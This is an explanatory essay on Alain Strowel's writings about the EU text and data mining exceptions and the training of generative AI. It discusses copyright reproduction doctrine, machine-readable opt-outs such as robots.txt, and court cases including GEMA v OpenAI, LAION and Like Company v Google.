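# Alain Strowel on text and data mining exceptions and the training of generative AI in EU law

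## The two EU mining exceptions and Strowel's writings on them

Alain Strowel is a Belgian professor of intellectual property law. Since 2019 he has written about text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text, images, sound or data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Software usually has to copy works before it can mine them, and in the European Union copying generally requires the rightholder's permission. A 2019 directive created two exceptions. Lawmakers wrote them before ChatGPT and similar tools reached the public. Lawyers have since argued over whether companies can rely on them to train generative AI models, which learn from existing works how to produce new text, images or music. Strowel has written about how far the exceptions reach, how rightholders can refuse mining and, more recently, payment for creators.

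### Why copying for analysis needs permission

Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts, so a doctor who reads two hundred journal articles and tallies the side effects in them needs nobody's permission. A program that produces the same tally will normally download the articles, convert them to a common format and store them, and each step can create a copy. EU law defines the reproductions that authors control very broadly, including even technical copies that last a moment. The European Copyright Society, in *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), traces this choice to the EU's 1991 directive on computer programs and adds that several copyright scholars still contest it.

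Other features of EU law also narrow a miner's options, as Margoni and Kretschmer explain in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions* (2022). The threshold for copyright protection is low, and even eleven consecutive words can meet it. A separate database right lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting a substantial part of its contents, even if the database is not original. Exceptions form a closed list, and courts must read them narrowly. The facts in a work are free for anyone to use, but a miner often cannot reach them by machine without making a copy that a rightholder controls. Margoni and Kretschmer regard this as a disguised enclosure of facts and data.

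American law has a general fair-use clause that lets courts excuse copying not covered by a specific exception. Strowel (2025), in *The risks of AI slop and AI model collapse*, calls it a safety valve that the EU lacks. Under it, a US appeals court in 2009 excused copying an entire manuscript to check it for plagiarism. Ducato and Strowel (2019), in *Limitations to Text and Data Mining and Consumer Empowerment*, cite that ruling among several and observe that such uses are not exempt from copyright in the EU, unless courts adopt the narrower idea of infringement that Strowel defends.

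Some mining needs no permission. According to Recital 9 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Copyright in the Digital Single Market (CDSM) Directive, this includes mining bare facts and any mining that involves no copying. Recitals are explanatory and do not bind. Recital 9 also leaves in place an older exception for temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process and serve only a lawful use or a network transmission. Ducato and Strowel (2021), in *Ensuring Text and Data Mining*, report that some scholars see no reproduction at all when a tool merely spots and counts the word "malaria" in a text. A researcher who builds a collection of articles and returns to it for months, however, keeps lasting copies, which the exception for temporary copies does not cover. Before 2019 member states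 could exempt copying for research but did not have to, and their rules varied. The UK, France, Estonia and Germany passed mining provisions between 2014 and 2017.

### What Articles 3 and 4 allow

Every member state must now provide both mining exceptions. The European Commission's 2016 proposal contained only the research exception, which became Article 3. According to Margoni and Kretschmer, Article 4, which is open to everybody, was added late in the negotiations after a proposal from the Dutch delegation.

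Both exceptions depend on Article 2(2), which defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique" that examines digital text and data to produce information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The choice of technique therefore matters little, as long as it is automated, analytical and meant to generate information. In 2019 Ducato and Strowel thought the wording broad enough to cover the mining applications then in use. Margoni and Kretschmer object to that breadth because, by bringing an activity under an exception, lawmakers have also implied that it needs one, and most machine learning meets the definition. They would have preferred a rule that extracting information from a work requires no exception.

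The two articles differ as follows.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose, including profit |
| Lawful access to the work | Necessary | Necessary |
| How long the miner may keep copies | As long as scientific research requires, including checks on results; storage must be secure | As long as the mining requires |
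| Can a contract override it? | No | Yes |
| Can rightholders opt out? | No | Yes, by an express reservation |

Article 3 benefits universities, research institutes, hospitals that carry out research, publicly accessible libraries and museums, archives, and film or audio heritage institutions. A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. It loses the exception if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results. Universities may still mine with private partners and use those partners' tools. Rossana Ducato, who wrote the critical section of her 2021 article with Strowel, objects that Article 3 excludes a good deal of real research, such as work by journalists who check sources, start-ups, independent researchers, and academics between short-term contracts.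 They must rely on Article 4, which allows rightholders to refuse.

Neither exception gives anyone a right to obtain a work. The miner must already have lawful access, through an open-access policy, a subscription or other lawful means. Content freely available online also counts as lawfully accessible. A university that cannot afford a journal therefore cannot mine it. Once the university subscribes, the publisher cannot prohibit mining for research by contract, as Bernt Hugenholtz points out in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*. But the publisher can raise the subscription price, and Ducato thinks publishers might do so for all research organisations.

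A higher price would undermine the lawmakers' view of compensation. In recital 17 they reasoned that mining by research bodies does rightholders minimal harm, and concluded that member states should not provide compensation for it. The recital refers to the directive's mining "exceptions" in the plural, but its reasoning concerns only research. Ducato finds it unclear whether the recital also covers Article 4. She would extend the reasoning to Article 4 only case by case, for example where the miner has no commercial purpose or does not compete directly with the rightholder.

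The two exceptions differ on contracts because Article 7(1) makes terms contrary to Article 3 unenforceable but does not mention Article 4, so a website's terms of use can forbid commercial mining. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a dispute about a site that compared flight prices, the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that contracts can restrict the use of data that no intellectual property right protects. Under Article 4(3), a rightholder can also reserve their rights unilaterally, without a contract. For content on the open web, the directive refers to "machine-readable means", and what that requires in practice is disputed.

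A reservation under Article 4 does not bind a university that mines for research under Article 3, but it may still affect the university indirectly by reducing the sources it can lawfully access. The European Copyright Society asks the EU to examine whether opt-outs have this effect.

Ducato reads Article 4 as requiring miners, in principle, to delete all their copies once the mining is over. A scientist who relied on Article 4 would in theory have no corpus left when submitting a paper to a journal, so reviewers could not check the findings against it. Article 3 avoids this problem. It also lets rightholders protect the security and integrity of the systems that hold their works, for instance through user authentication, as long as the measures do not go beyond what that aim requires.

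Only Article 4 expressly refers to copyright in computer programs, so a company could apparently mine code on terms that Article 3 does not give a university's computer scientists. Ducato considers this an inconsistency, which an older exception for studying how programs work only partly fixes. Margoni and Kretschmer read the text more generously, arguing that the general reproduction right in Article 3 already includes copies of software, though arguably not adaptations of it. Their reading seems more workable, since it is hard to see why lawmakers would have wanted to favour companies here.

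Both articles cover only reproduction and extraction, so a miner who publishes protected passages needs another legal basis. Article 7(2) also subjects both to the three-step test, under which an exception applies only in special cases that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. In 2021 Ducato doubted that most publishers could show such a conflict, because few based their business model on mining revenue, although some already sold mining as an extra service. That premise had weakened by January 2025, when the European Copyright Society described AI training as a field already moving to licensing by default and accepted that licensing datasets for mining might be relevant when a court applies the test to Article 4.

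### Strowel's posts and publications

Strowel has been a member of the Brussels bar since 1988 and has taught at UCLouvain and Saint-Louis University in Brussels, according to re-imagine.eu's *Why europe*. The Parliament Magazine's *Alain Strowel*, a speaker page for an April 2026 event, lists him as a professor at UCLouvain and a senior partner at the law firm Pierstone. He co-heads the firm's intellectual property practice, according to *Pierstone* in the lawyers' directory Legal 500, and his clients include technology and software companies and trade associations.

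Strowel also has a business interest in rights metadata, the structured data that identify a work, its rightholders and the permitted uses. He is co-founder and legal counsel of Valunode, an Estonian company developing a marketplace for verifiable data of this kind. He discloses this in a footnote to his 2025 article. The disclosure is relevant because the article recommends better metadata as a way for creators to exercise their rights.

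In his first two articles on mining, both written with Ducato, Strowel treated intellectual property mainly as an obstacle to useful analysis. The 2019 article was about software that helps consumers make informed decisions, including tools that pick out what matters in privacy policies and standard contracts. Strowel and Ducato argued for a right to "machine legibility" and found that the new exceptions did not remove the obstacles to one. In the 2021 article, published in the *European Intellectual Property Review*, they examined the exceptions in detail and warned that flaws in them could stifle AI development in Europe.

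Technopolis Group's *Study on copyright and new technologies*, prepared for the European Commission, followed in 2022. Its second part covers AI in the visual arts, music, film and video games, and draws on interviews and a survey of legal experts and industry representatives. According to Technopolis Group, Strowel carried it out with Sari Depreeuw, Luc Desaunettes-Barbero and María del Carmen Calatrava Moreno. The Commission paid for the study, but the views in it are the authors' own.

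After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Strowel's emphasis shifted towards creators. *ChatGPT and Generative AI Tools: Theft of Intellectual Labor?* (Strowel, 2023), a four-page opinion, reviews the scraping of data for generative AI and the first court cases about it. He then wrote a book on AI for lawyers with François Wéry, a lawyer and physicist by training. Larcier published it in March 2025, according to the Barreau de Bruxelles' course notice *L'IA pour les juristes* (2025). Strowel's latest article appeared in the October issue of Pin Code (2025), a Luxembourg law review, and went online on 13 January 2026. It argues that AI developers depend on new human work and proposes a right to payment that authors and performers could not waive.

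Strowel's main concern was at first to remove obstacles to mining. About six years later, it was to secure payment for the people whose works AI companies use. The two positions are compatible, since someone can believe that mining does not infringe copyright and still want creators to be paid for it. But a sentence from 2021 about freeing up data for AI is poor evidence of what Strowel thinks about generative models today.

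The criticisms of Articles 3 and 4 described above appear in section 3 of the 2021 article. In the acknowledgements, Ducato and Strowel attribute that section to Ducato and section 4 to Strowel, but say that they conceived the article together and share its views. In section 4, Strowel argues that mining does not use a work as an expressive work and so should not infringe copyright in the first place.

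Strowel is one of the seventeen signatories of the European Copyright Society's opinion of January 2025, but he did not draft it. Six other members of the society did: Séverine Dusollier, Martin Kretschmer, Thomas Margoni, Péter Mezei, João Pedro Quintais and Ole-Andreas Rognstad. The society, founded in 2012, brings together copyright scholars from various European countries. It takes neither funding nor instructions from interested parties, and its opinions represent the views of a majority of its members.

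The opinion is hard to reconcile with Strowel's section of the 2021 article. According to the European Copyright Society, mining protected content appears in most cases to reproduce a work under EU law, and so requires authorisation or an exception. The Society adds in a footnote that some signatories, whom it does not name, dispute the EU's broad notion of reproduction. Strowel's earlier argument suggests that he is probably one of them, so his signature is weak evidence that he has abandoned that argument.

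## Does training a generative model count as text and data mining?

Strowel's 2021 argument and the opinion he signed in 2025 lead to different answers. According to the opinion, Articles 3 and 4 can cover part of the training process. An adviser to the EU's highest court came close to that view in November 2026, but the Court itself has not ruled yet.

### The 2021 argument

Strowel first worked out his argument in a 2018 book chapter, then applied it to mining in his section of Ducato and Strowel's 2021 article. It has four steps:

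1. Copyright protects expression that an author addresses to a public. It does not protect facts, correlations or ideas.
2. EU law defines reproduction but does not say when a reproduction infringes, so courts can supply the test. Strowel proposes that a copy should infringe only if someone uses the work as a work and a public perceives it as one.
3. Mining uses works as data. Nobody reads the copies, and the result is information.
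4. Copies made for mining therefore do not infringe, and a miner needs no exception for them.

Strowel bases the first step on history. Copyright began more than three centuries ago to promote public learning as well as to pay authors, and he finds both aims in the continental tradition too. Digital technology then multiplied copies, and the old definition of reproduction expanded to include them. Many of these copies are only inputs to a service and have no value of their own, but rightholders came to expect payment for all of them.

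The second step depends on a gap in the legislation. The right to communicate a work requires a public, but the legislation does not mention one for the reproduction right. Under EU design law, infringement depends on whether a product makes a different overall impression on an informed user. The copyright directives contain no comparable test, and Strowel wants to fill the gap with one based on the audience.

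Strowel's examples for the third step are all analytical tools. BlueDot, which warned of the coronavirus outbreak early, went through 100,000 news reports a day in 65 languages and compared what it found with flight records. A plagiarism checker copies essays to compare them. Google scanned whole books so that people could find those containing a given word, and in 2015 a US appeals court ruled this fair use because the copying served to provide information about the books. His test would let European courts reach the same result.

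### How the argument fares against EU law

The second step is the easiest to challenge. Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive, the 2001 law that contains the general reproduction right, covers "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". Strowel can answer that this defines reproduction but doesn't set the test for infringement. But the same directive has an exception for temporary copies. If copies that nobody perceives never infringed, lawmakers would have had no reason to exempt some of them.

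The case law gives Strowel mixed support. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice considered a media-monitoring firm that scanned newspaper articles, searched them for keywords and kept each hit with five words on either side. The Court held that storing and printing such an extract could amount to reproduction. This seems to count against Strowel, although the firm's clients did read the extracts. *Pelham* (2019) is more helpful to him. The Court held that a musician who takes a sample from a recording does not reproduce it if the altered sample is unrecognisable to the ear. The case concerned record producers' rights rather than authors' copyright, but the Court judged the copying by what a listener would perceive.

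Another objection is that lawmakers would not have written exceptions for mining if it were already lawful. Strowel replies in a footnote that some exceptions only confirm that conduct is lawful, without implying that it would otherwise infringe. This reply works reasonably well for Article 3 but badly for Article 4, which lets rightholders reserve mining for themselves. They could not do that unless they already had a right over mining.

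He also argues from the older research exception, which requires users to name the source and author. This duty makes sense for a published quotation but not for an internal copy that no one will see, so he infers that lawmakers had only published copies in mind. The inference is weak because the same provision waives the duty where naming the source is impossible.

Generative AI makes the third step harder to defend. BlueDot produced a warning about a disease, which readers would not have mistaken for journalism. A language model learns to predict which words follow which, so it learns from the author's choice and order of words, and it then produces text for people to read. Strowel's 2021 section describes works as inputs for searching a corpus and finding patterns, a description that does not obviously fit ChatGPT. The article also cites a warning from the American scholars Mark Lemley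 and Bryan Casey that courts might refuse to excuse machine learning because it uses entire databases for commercial purposes.

His test can still be applied to such a model. If a chatbot produces a new story that resembles no particular one, the public does not perceive any of the training works, and there is no infringement at any stage. If it recites an existing story, the output infringes. Infringement therefore depends entirely on the output, not the training. Guido Westkamp, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Westkamp on The Freedom to Mine and Train AI Models* (2026), similarly objects in the current debate that how long a copy lasts reveals little about the interests at stake. But one of the interests he names is economic substitution, and Strowel's test gives no protection to a writer whose work is replaced by a chatbot that doesn't reproduce a recognisable line of it.

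### The parallel argument about databases

The database right protects investment, so a test about expression cannot show that mining falls outside it. The introduction to the 2021 article concedes that the right covers extraction of a substantial part of a database, whatever the purpose. Strowel therefore argues from the aim of the right, which the Court of Justice has described as preventing others from reconstituting a database at a fraction of its cost. The Court has also said that the right does not cover consulting a database. Strowel considers mining a form of consultation because it does not rebuild the database. Forbidding it would give database makers control over bare facts, which the recitals of the Database Directive rule out. He adds that mining might count as the "normal use" that the directive guarantees to lawful users.

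The sources he cites only partly support him. He takes the point about consultation from *Directmedia* (2008), but the Court held there that transferring entries from a list of poems could still be extraction, even if someone looked at each one on screen first. He also cites a January 2021 opinion by Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court. Szpunar wanted national courts to ask whether an extraction endangers the maker's chance of recovering the investment. The Court adopted that condition in *CV-Online Latvia* in June 2021, after the article had appeared as a working paper. But it also held that a search engine that copies and indexes a whole database extracts its contents. A company that downloads a database for training probably extracts its contents too, and the dispute would then be about harm to the investment.

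### The position Strowel signed in 2025

The European Copyright Society's starting point is closer to Strowel's earlier view than its conclusion is. It accepts that the reproduction and extraction rights do not obviously apply to every case of training. It then turns to recital 105 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, which presupposes that any use of protected content requires the rightholder's permission unless an exception applies.

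Unlike the recital, Article 53(1)(c) of the Act is binding. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes large generative models, to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive. This duty would be odd if training needed no permission. A defender of the 2021 argument could reply that the AI Act leaves copyright law unchanged, so lawmakers may have been mistaken about it. To accept this reply, a court would have to reject an assumption that lawmakers made in both 2019 and 2024.

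The society reads the definition of TDM as broad enough to include the training of generative models. The exceptions do not, however, cover communicating works to the public, building a trained model into a product, putting it on the market or generating output. The society leaves open whether every copy made to produce a trained model counts as mining. It also considers the law very uncertain on memorisation, where a model retains passages from its training data.

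This is narrower than the 2021 argument because a developer needs an exception and must meet its conditions. It is also wider, because the developer can rely on the exception even if training draws on a work's expression, a use that would at least raise a question under Strowel's test.

### The case that generative training is not mining

In a 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Nicola Lucchi argues that the mining exceptions do not fit generative training. He says lawmakers designed them for analysis, not for systems that absorb expressive works to synthesise new content.

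Tim Dornis, a law professor, and Sebastian Stober, a computer scientist, made a more technical version of the objection in a 2024 study for a German authors' initiative. They argue that mining extracts the meaning of a text, such as the side effects reported in a medical article, while generative training also captures how the author expressed it, which is what copyright protects.

The difference they describe is real, but the definition in Article 2(2) does not depend on it. Regularities in how words follow one another are patterns and correlations, and the definition allows for other kinds of information too. A better textual objection might be that mining must aim "to generate information", while developers train a chatbot to write. But training first produces information about language, which the model then uses, and most commercial mining also serves some further purpose, such as producing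 warnings in BlueDot's case.

Lucchi is right that the lawmakers of 2019 did not foresee today's chatbots, but those of 2024 knew about them and still linked model providers' duties to Article 4. The European Commission also appears to think that the exception covers AI training. According to the think tank CEPA, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has insisted that it does, while the Parliament is exploring whether to force developers to take licences. Lucchi's objection may therefore be a better argument for changing the law than for reading it differently.

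Even if training is mining, opponents can still invoke the three-step test, arguing that training conflicts with the normal exploitation of works because chatbots flood the market with cheap substitutes. The European Copyright Society rejects this argument as a matter of law. It reasons that Article 4 exempts copying for mining, so the test should assess how that copying affects markets and disregard later competition from a model's output.

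The society concedes that sales of licences may be relevant, which could become important as the licensing market grows. But if every possible licence counted as normal exploitation, no exception would survive, because rightholders could always offer to sell the exempted use. Article 4 also lets rightholders who want to sell licences reserve their rights first. This makes a conflict with normal exploitation harder to show, provided that reservations work in practice.

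### GEMA v OpenAI

The Munich Regional Court ruled less favourably for developers in November 2025. GEMA, a German collecting society for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The court ruled out coincidence because of the lyrics' length and complexity, and found that the underlying models had memorised them.

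The court then held that a text memorised in a model's parameters is a reproduction. OpenAI had argued that the parameters reflect what a model has learned from all its data and do not store particular texts. The court considered it enough that the lyrics were fixed in some form and that a user could make them perceptible again.

The court held that the text and data mining exception did not cover OpenAI's memorisation of lyrics. It accepted that the exception can cover copies made to assemble and prepare a training corpus, because those copies serve later analysis. Memorised lyrics, it reasoned, serve no analysis and interfere with the authors' ability to exploit their work. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in the answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

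Guadamuz (2025), in *We need to talk about the EU TDM exception and AI training*, compares the GEMA ruling with an earlier German one, which the dataset maker LAION won. The opposite results need not conflict, because the cases concerned different stages. LAION had assembled a dataset, while GEMA complained about a finished model and its answers.

Strowel's 2021 test would produce the same result for the answers but not for the parameters. Nobody can read a song in a list of numbers, so under his test nothing infringes until the chatbot outputs the song. This difference may matter a good deal for remedies, even though GEMA also had to prove memorisation through the answers. A developer can filter infringing answers, but if the model itself contains an infringing copy, a filter does not remove it.

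### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case at the Court of Justice began with a claim by Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals. The company claims that Google used its articles to train the large language models behind the Gemini chatbot, and that Gemini reproduced the articles and made them available in its answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A court in Budapest referred four questions, two of them about training. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urged the Court to be cautious.

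In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, published on 3 November, Szpunar (2026) advises the Court not to answer the questions about training. He finds no support for the assumption that Google trained its models on the articles at issue. He also reasons that Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, which covers only online uses, and that training is not an online use.

He discusses training anyway, but warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. He thinks that training a language model on protected works involves reproducing them, contrary to Strowel's 2021 argument, but he considers training generally permissible under the mining exception. He also finds that it passes the three-step test, as a special case that neither conflicts with normal exploitation nor causes unreasonable prejudice. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that developers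 must still respect reservations and may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or bypass technical protection.

Szpunar's approach to chatbots that retrieve articles live is closer to that of Strowel, who would judge the copying by the expression that reaches a reader. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), whether such use falls within the reproduction right depends on two factors. One is whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall. The other is whether its answer repeats the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. An answer that only relates facts from a lawfully retrieved article stays outside the right. For training, Szpunar relies on the exception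 instead.

The Opinion's economic reasoning may be weak. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 premises about markets in the Opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, but according to Schrepel, no competition authority has found that they can.

Szpunar's Opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating but have set no date for judgment. Their ruling will bind the Hungarian court and other national courts that face the same problem. But if the judges follow his advice on admissibility, they will not address training, and national courts will have only his provisional views to guide them.

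### One short story in five stages

Suppose a Belgian novelist posts a short story on her website, open to everyone, without reserving any rights, and a Belgian company downloads it to train a chatbot. Strowel's 2021 test and the position he signed in 2025 would apply roughly as follows.

| Stage | 2021 test | 2025 position |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping: a crawler downloads the story | No infringement, as nobody reads the copy | A reproduction, which Article 4 permits if it serves mining |
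| Dataset: the company cleans the text and stores it with millions of others | No infringement, unless people receive the dataset to read | A reproduction; Article 4 applies if this step counts as mining, and only for as long as the mining requires |
| Training: software adjusts the model to predict the story's words | Probably no infringement, though the model does learn from the wording | Mining under the broad definition, so Article 4 permits the copies |
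| Model weights: the company keeps the finished model and sells access | No infringement, as nobody can perceive the story in the weights | Uncertain if the model has memorised the story; the exceptions do not cover marketing the model |
| Output: a user asks for a story | Infringement if recognisable expression from the story reaches the user | The exceptions do not apply, and the ordinary rules on infringement decide |

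On these facts, the company can train its model under either approach, but it is liable under both if the chatbot recites the story. The Munich court would probably also find an infringement at the fourth stage if the model had memorised the text.

The results differ if the novelist has validly reserved her rights. Under the 2025 position, the copying in the first three stages would then be unlawful without her permission. Under the 2021 test, her reservation would have no effect in copyright, because the company would not be using anything she controls. The results also differ if the crawler takes the story from a pirate site. Under the 2025 position, the exception does not apply because the company lacks lawful access. The 2021 test covers only how a work is used and who perceives it, so the source of the copy has no obvious relevance.

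## Can rightholders opt out in a way machines can read?

Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive lets rightholders opt out of AI training, but an opt-out has little effect unless crawlers can find it and act on it. German, Dutch and Danish courts have set different standards for machine-readable opt-outs, and the industry has not settled on a format. Strowel first approached the problem from the miner's side and later from the creator's.

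### What the directive asks for

To opt out under Article 4(3), rightholders must have "expressly reserved" the use of their works "in an appropriate manner", for example by machine-readable means if the content is publicly available online. Recital 18 is stricter in accepting only machine-readable means for such content, but these include both metadata and a website's terms and conditions. For other content, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough.

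The reference to website terms is the main source of difficulty, since lawyers write terms for people to read. The drafters may have meant terms in a format that software can process, or they may have thought that any text on a web page qualifies because a computer can load it. In 2021 Ducato listed website terms and machine-readable means as alternatives, which suggests she thought ordinary written terms were enough.

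The most common technical signal is robots.txt, a text file in the main directory of a website. A site that wants to keep Google from training AI on its photo pages could write:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /photos/
```

The first line identifies the crawler the rule applies to, and the second tells it to stay out of a folder. The file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. Still, Ducato, following Hugenholtz, accepted in 2021 that robots.txt was enough to reserve rights. Szpunar took the same view in his November 2026 Opinion and, as Cornelißen reports, expressly included Google-Extended.

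A robots.txt file applies only to the website it sits on, so it has no effect on copies of a picture elsewhere. Whoever runs the website controls the file, so a photographer who sells through an agency cannot edit the one on the agency's site. A signal attached to the work, such as metadata inside the image file, can travel with each copy, but it is lost if someone removes the metadata, for example by taking a screenshot.

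### From machine legibility to rights metadata

In *Limitations to Text and Data Mining and Consumer Empowerment* (2019), Ducato and Strowel worried that mining would be refused too often. They read the terms of sharing-economy platforms. BlaBlaCar, a ride-sharing service, prohibited mining a substantial part of its site. Another platform, Bar d'Office, barred users from obtaining material by any means it had not intentionally provided. Ducato and Strowel concluded that outside software could not analyse Bar d'Office's legal documents. A platform's terms might therefore block a tool that checks them for unfairness and warns consumers.

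Their answer was a right to "machine legibility", which would let software read such documents on a consumer's behalf. They based part of the argument on consumer and data protection law, which requires businesses to be transparent. They reasoned that a company that must give its customers clear information should not be able to stop their software from reading it. They called this a last line of defence against bans on mining.

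Two years later, in her part of their joint article, Ducato expected Article 4 to have little effect online because many platforms already prohibited mining in their terms or blocked crawlers. Without machine-readable licences, a miner would have to check each website's terms, possibly under different national laws, which she considered impractical for a technique that depends on automation. She and Strowel also cited a survey by library associations reporting that publishers had responded to mining by suspending a whole campus's access, limiting downloads to one document or adding CAPTCHAs, even though the universities had paid for access.

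By 2025 Strowel, writing alone, wanted to make exclusive rights easier to exercise. Alongside the right to payment, he proposed a trusted technical infrastructure based on standardised copyright metadata. The metadata would also remove the need to check sites one by one, so in that respect his proposal fits the position he took with Ducato in 2021. But if reserving rights becomes easy and reliable, more people will probably do it, and less material will be free to mine. Strowel and Ducato would have seen that as a drawback in 2021, whereas in 2025 Strowel seems willing to accept it so that creators can bargain.

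Strowel acknowledges that similar plans have failed before. In the late 1990s rightholders had high hopes for rights-management information systems, and the InfoSoc Directive of 2001 gave the systems legal protection, but they were never widely used. Strowel blames their closed design, since companies and groups had each built their own. He sees more promise in current work by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the JPEG Trust standards project and an EU task force on copyright infrastructure.

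He also has a stake in the outcome through Valunode, a company he co-founded. Its planned marketplace would let rightholders declare their works and receive certificates of machine-readable rights data. The company would presumably benefit if lawmakers required developers to consult such data. His explanation of the earlier failures also applies to Valunode, because a private marketplace that does not work with its rivals could become another closed system.

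### Four questions the European Copyright Society left open

The opinion that Strowel signed in January 2025, but did not draft, is more cautious about technology. The European Copyright Society asks the EU to clarify four things about opt-outs:

- Which technologies count? The society wants regular reviews, so that no single technical solution becomes mandatory.
- Who may opt out? Collecting societies and licensees, such as publishing houses, have issued reservations that resemble press releases, and it isn't clear that all of them had the right to do so.
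- When must the reservation exist? A rightholder may object only after a company has already mined the work.
- Where must it appear? It could be at the source, meaning the site that stores or provides the work, or it could apply to the work itself, for instance through a form on the developer's website.

The timing of an opt-out matters a great deal for generative models, because a developer can delete a file from a dataset but will find it much harder to remove that file's influence from a finished model. If late opt-outs applied to past training, companies could never be sure that a model was lawful. If they apply only to future training, most people who published work before they had heard of generative AI have lost their chance to keep it out of the first models.

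### The LAION case

LAION, a German non-profit association, built a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions. While building it, LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website, as Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* recounts. LAION then used a trained model to check whether the picture matched its description. The published dataset linked to the images but did not contain them. Kneschke sued over the download.

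CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* quotes the agency's terms, which barred visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site for any purpose, including scraping. A crawler would have had to read the page automatically to detect this ban, and doing so would already have breached it.

In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim. It held that LAION could rely on the German version of Article 3, the research exception, which has no opt-out. The court did not need to decide about Article 4, but it suggested that the agency's plain-language terms might well be machine-readable, because large language models can process ordinary text.

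The Hamburg appeal court confirmed the result on 10 December 2025 but disagreed about the terms. It held that Article 4 covered the download as well. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to hear landmark AI training copyright case*, the court reasoned that checking an image against its description already produces information, so it did not matter whether later AI training also counts as mining. The court let Kneschke rely on the agency's reservation because he had agreed to sell his pictures on the agency's conditions. This ruling partly answers the society's second question.

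The reservation failed because Kneschke had not shown that it was machine-readable when LAION used the photo, in the second half of 2021. As Paul Keller explains in Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), the court required that software be able to capture the text of the reservation, interpret it, and automatically leave out the works it covers. The agency's terms did not mention text and data mining, so a program would first have had to infer that the ban on bots included it.

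This standard seems right, and it is close to what Ducato wanted for miners in 2021. A requirement for machine-readable means would make little sense if a sentence that only a lawyer can apply could satisfy it. But the court assessed the technology of 2021, and Keller doubts that it would decide the same way on the facts of 2025. The same words could therefore become a valid opt-out because software has improved.

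The finding is open to some argument even for 2021. Ducato and Strowel's 2019 article described CLAUDETTE, a machine-learning tool that assessed whether consumer terms were fair, and Polisis, which analysed privacy policies. Software could therefore interpret some legal text before LAION made its copies. This does not establish that it could reliably detect a mining ban across millions of different websites, which Kneschke had to prove. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the rightholder must supply a machine-readable reservation, and the user must prove compliance with it.

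Other courts have taken different approaches, in cases that did not involve AI training. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court required reservations that automated systems can detect and process in practice, but it did not prescribe a standard. In October 2025 Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court was more generous to rightholders, holding that a ban on scraping in a publicly accessible web policy could be enough. This largely equates being online with being machine-readable, so the requirement adds little.

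Szpunar takes the middle view that website terms can work as an opt-out if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. His test depends on the tools miners actually use, and it may spare a small company from running an expensive language model on every page it visits. Like the rest of his remarks on training, this view does not bind the Court of Justice.

Kneschke's case has reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to the dpa-AFX report *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026). A few days later Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the court as poised to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice about mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exception. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision. A referral would bring the opt-out before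 the Court of Justice in a dispute where someone actually copied a reserved work. It might still leave generative training unresolved, because LAION copied the photo to check a dataset and did not train a model on it.

### Research datasets in commercial hands

The European Copyright Society also worried that the first Hamburg ruling might let companies obtain material whose owners had refused commercial mining, by using datasets that research bodies built under Article 3. The society wants the EU to prevent developers of general-purpose models from avoiding Article 4 in this way.

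The society's answer for LAION depends on the dataset containing the locations of images rather than the images themselves. A company that downloads the dataset still has to fetch the images, and it needs its own legal basis for copying them. This would probably be Article 4, or a licence if the rightholder has opted out. The society regards this as a proportionate balance between research and the other rights involved.

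The reasoning works well for a list of links but much less well for a dataset that includes the works, or for a finished model that a university gives to a company. In those cases the company may never visit the original website and see the reservation there. The society acknowledges elsewhere in its opinion that commercial use of such datasets and models raises unresolved questions.

The appeal court did not close this gap. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*, it held that LAION could rely on the research exception despite possible commercial use of the dataset, because the commercial providers had no decisive influence over LAION. The AI Act also offers limited help because, as the society points out, organisations that only scrape the web or prepare datasets may not count as model providers, in which case the Act's copyright duties don't apply to them.

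### The search for a common signal

Courts can reject inadequate opt-out signals but can't design a standard for them. In December 2025 the European Commission was consulting on a list of generally agreed opt-out protocols, which model providers would have to respect to meet their obligations under the AI Act. In November 2026, according to Cornelißen, Szpunar still described uniform standards as ideal and on their way, so the consultation had evidently not settled the matter.

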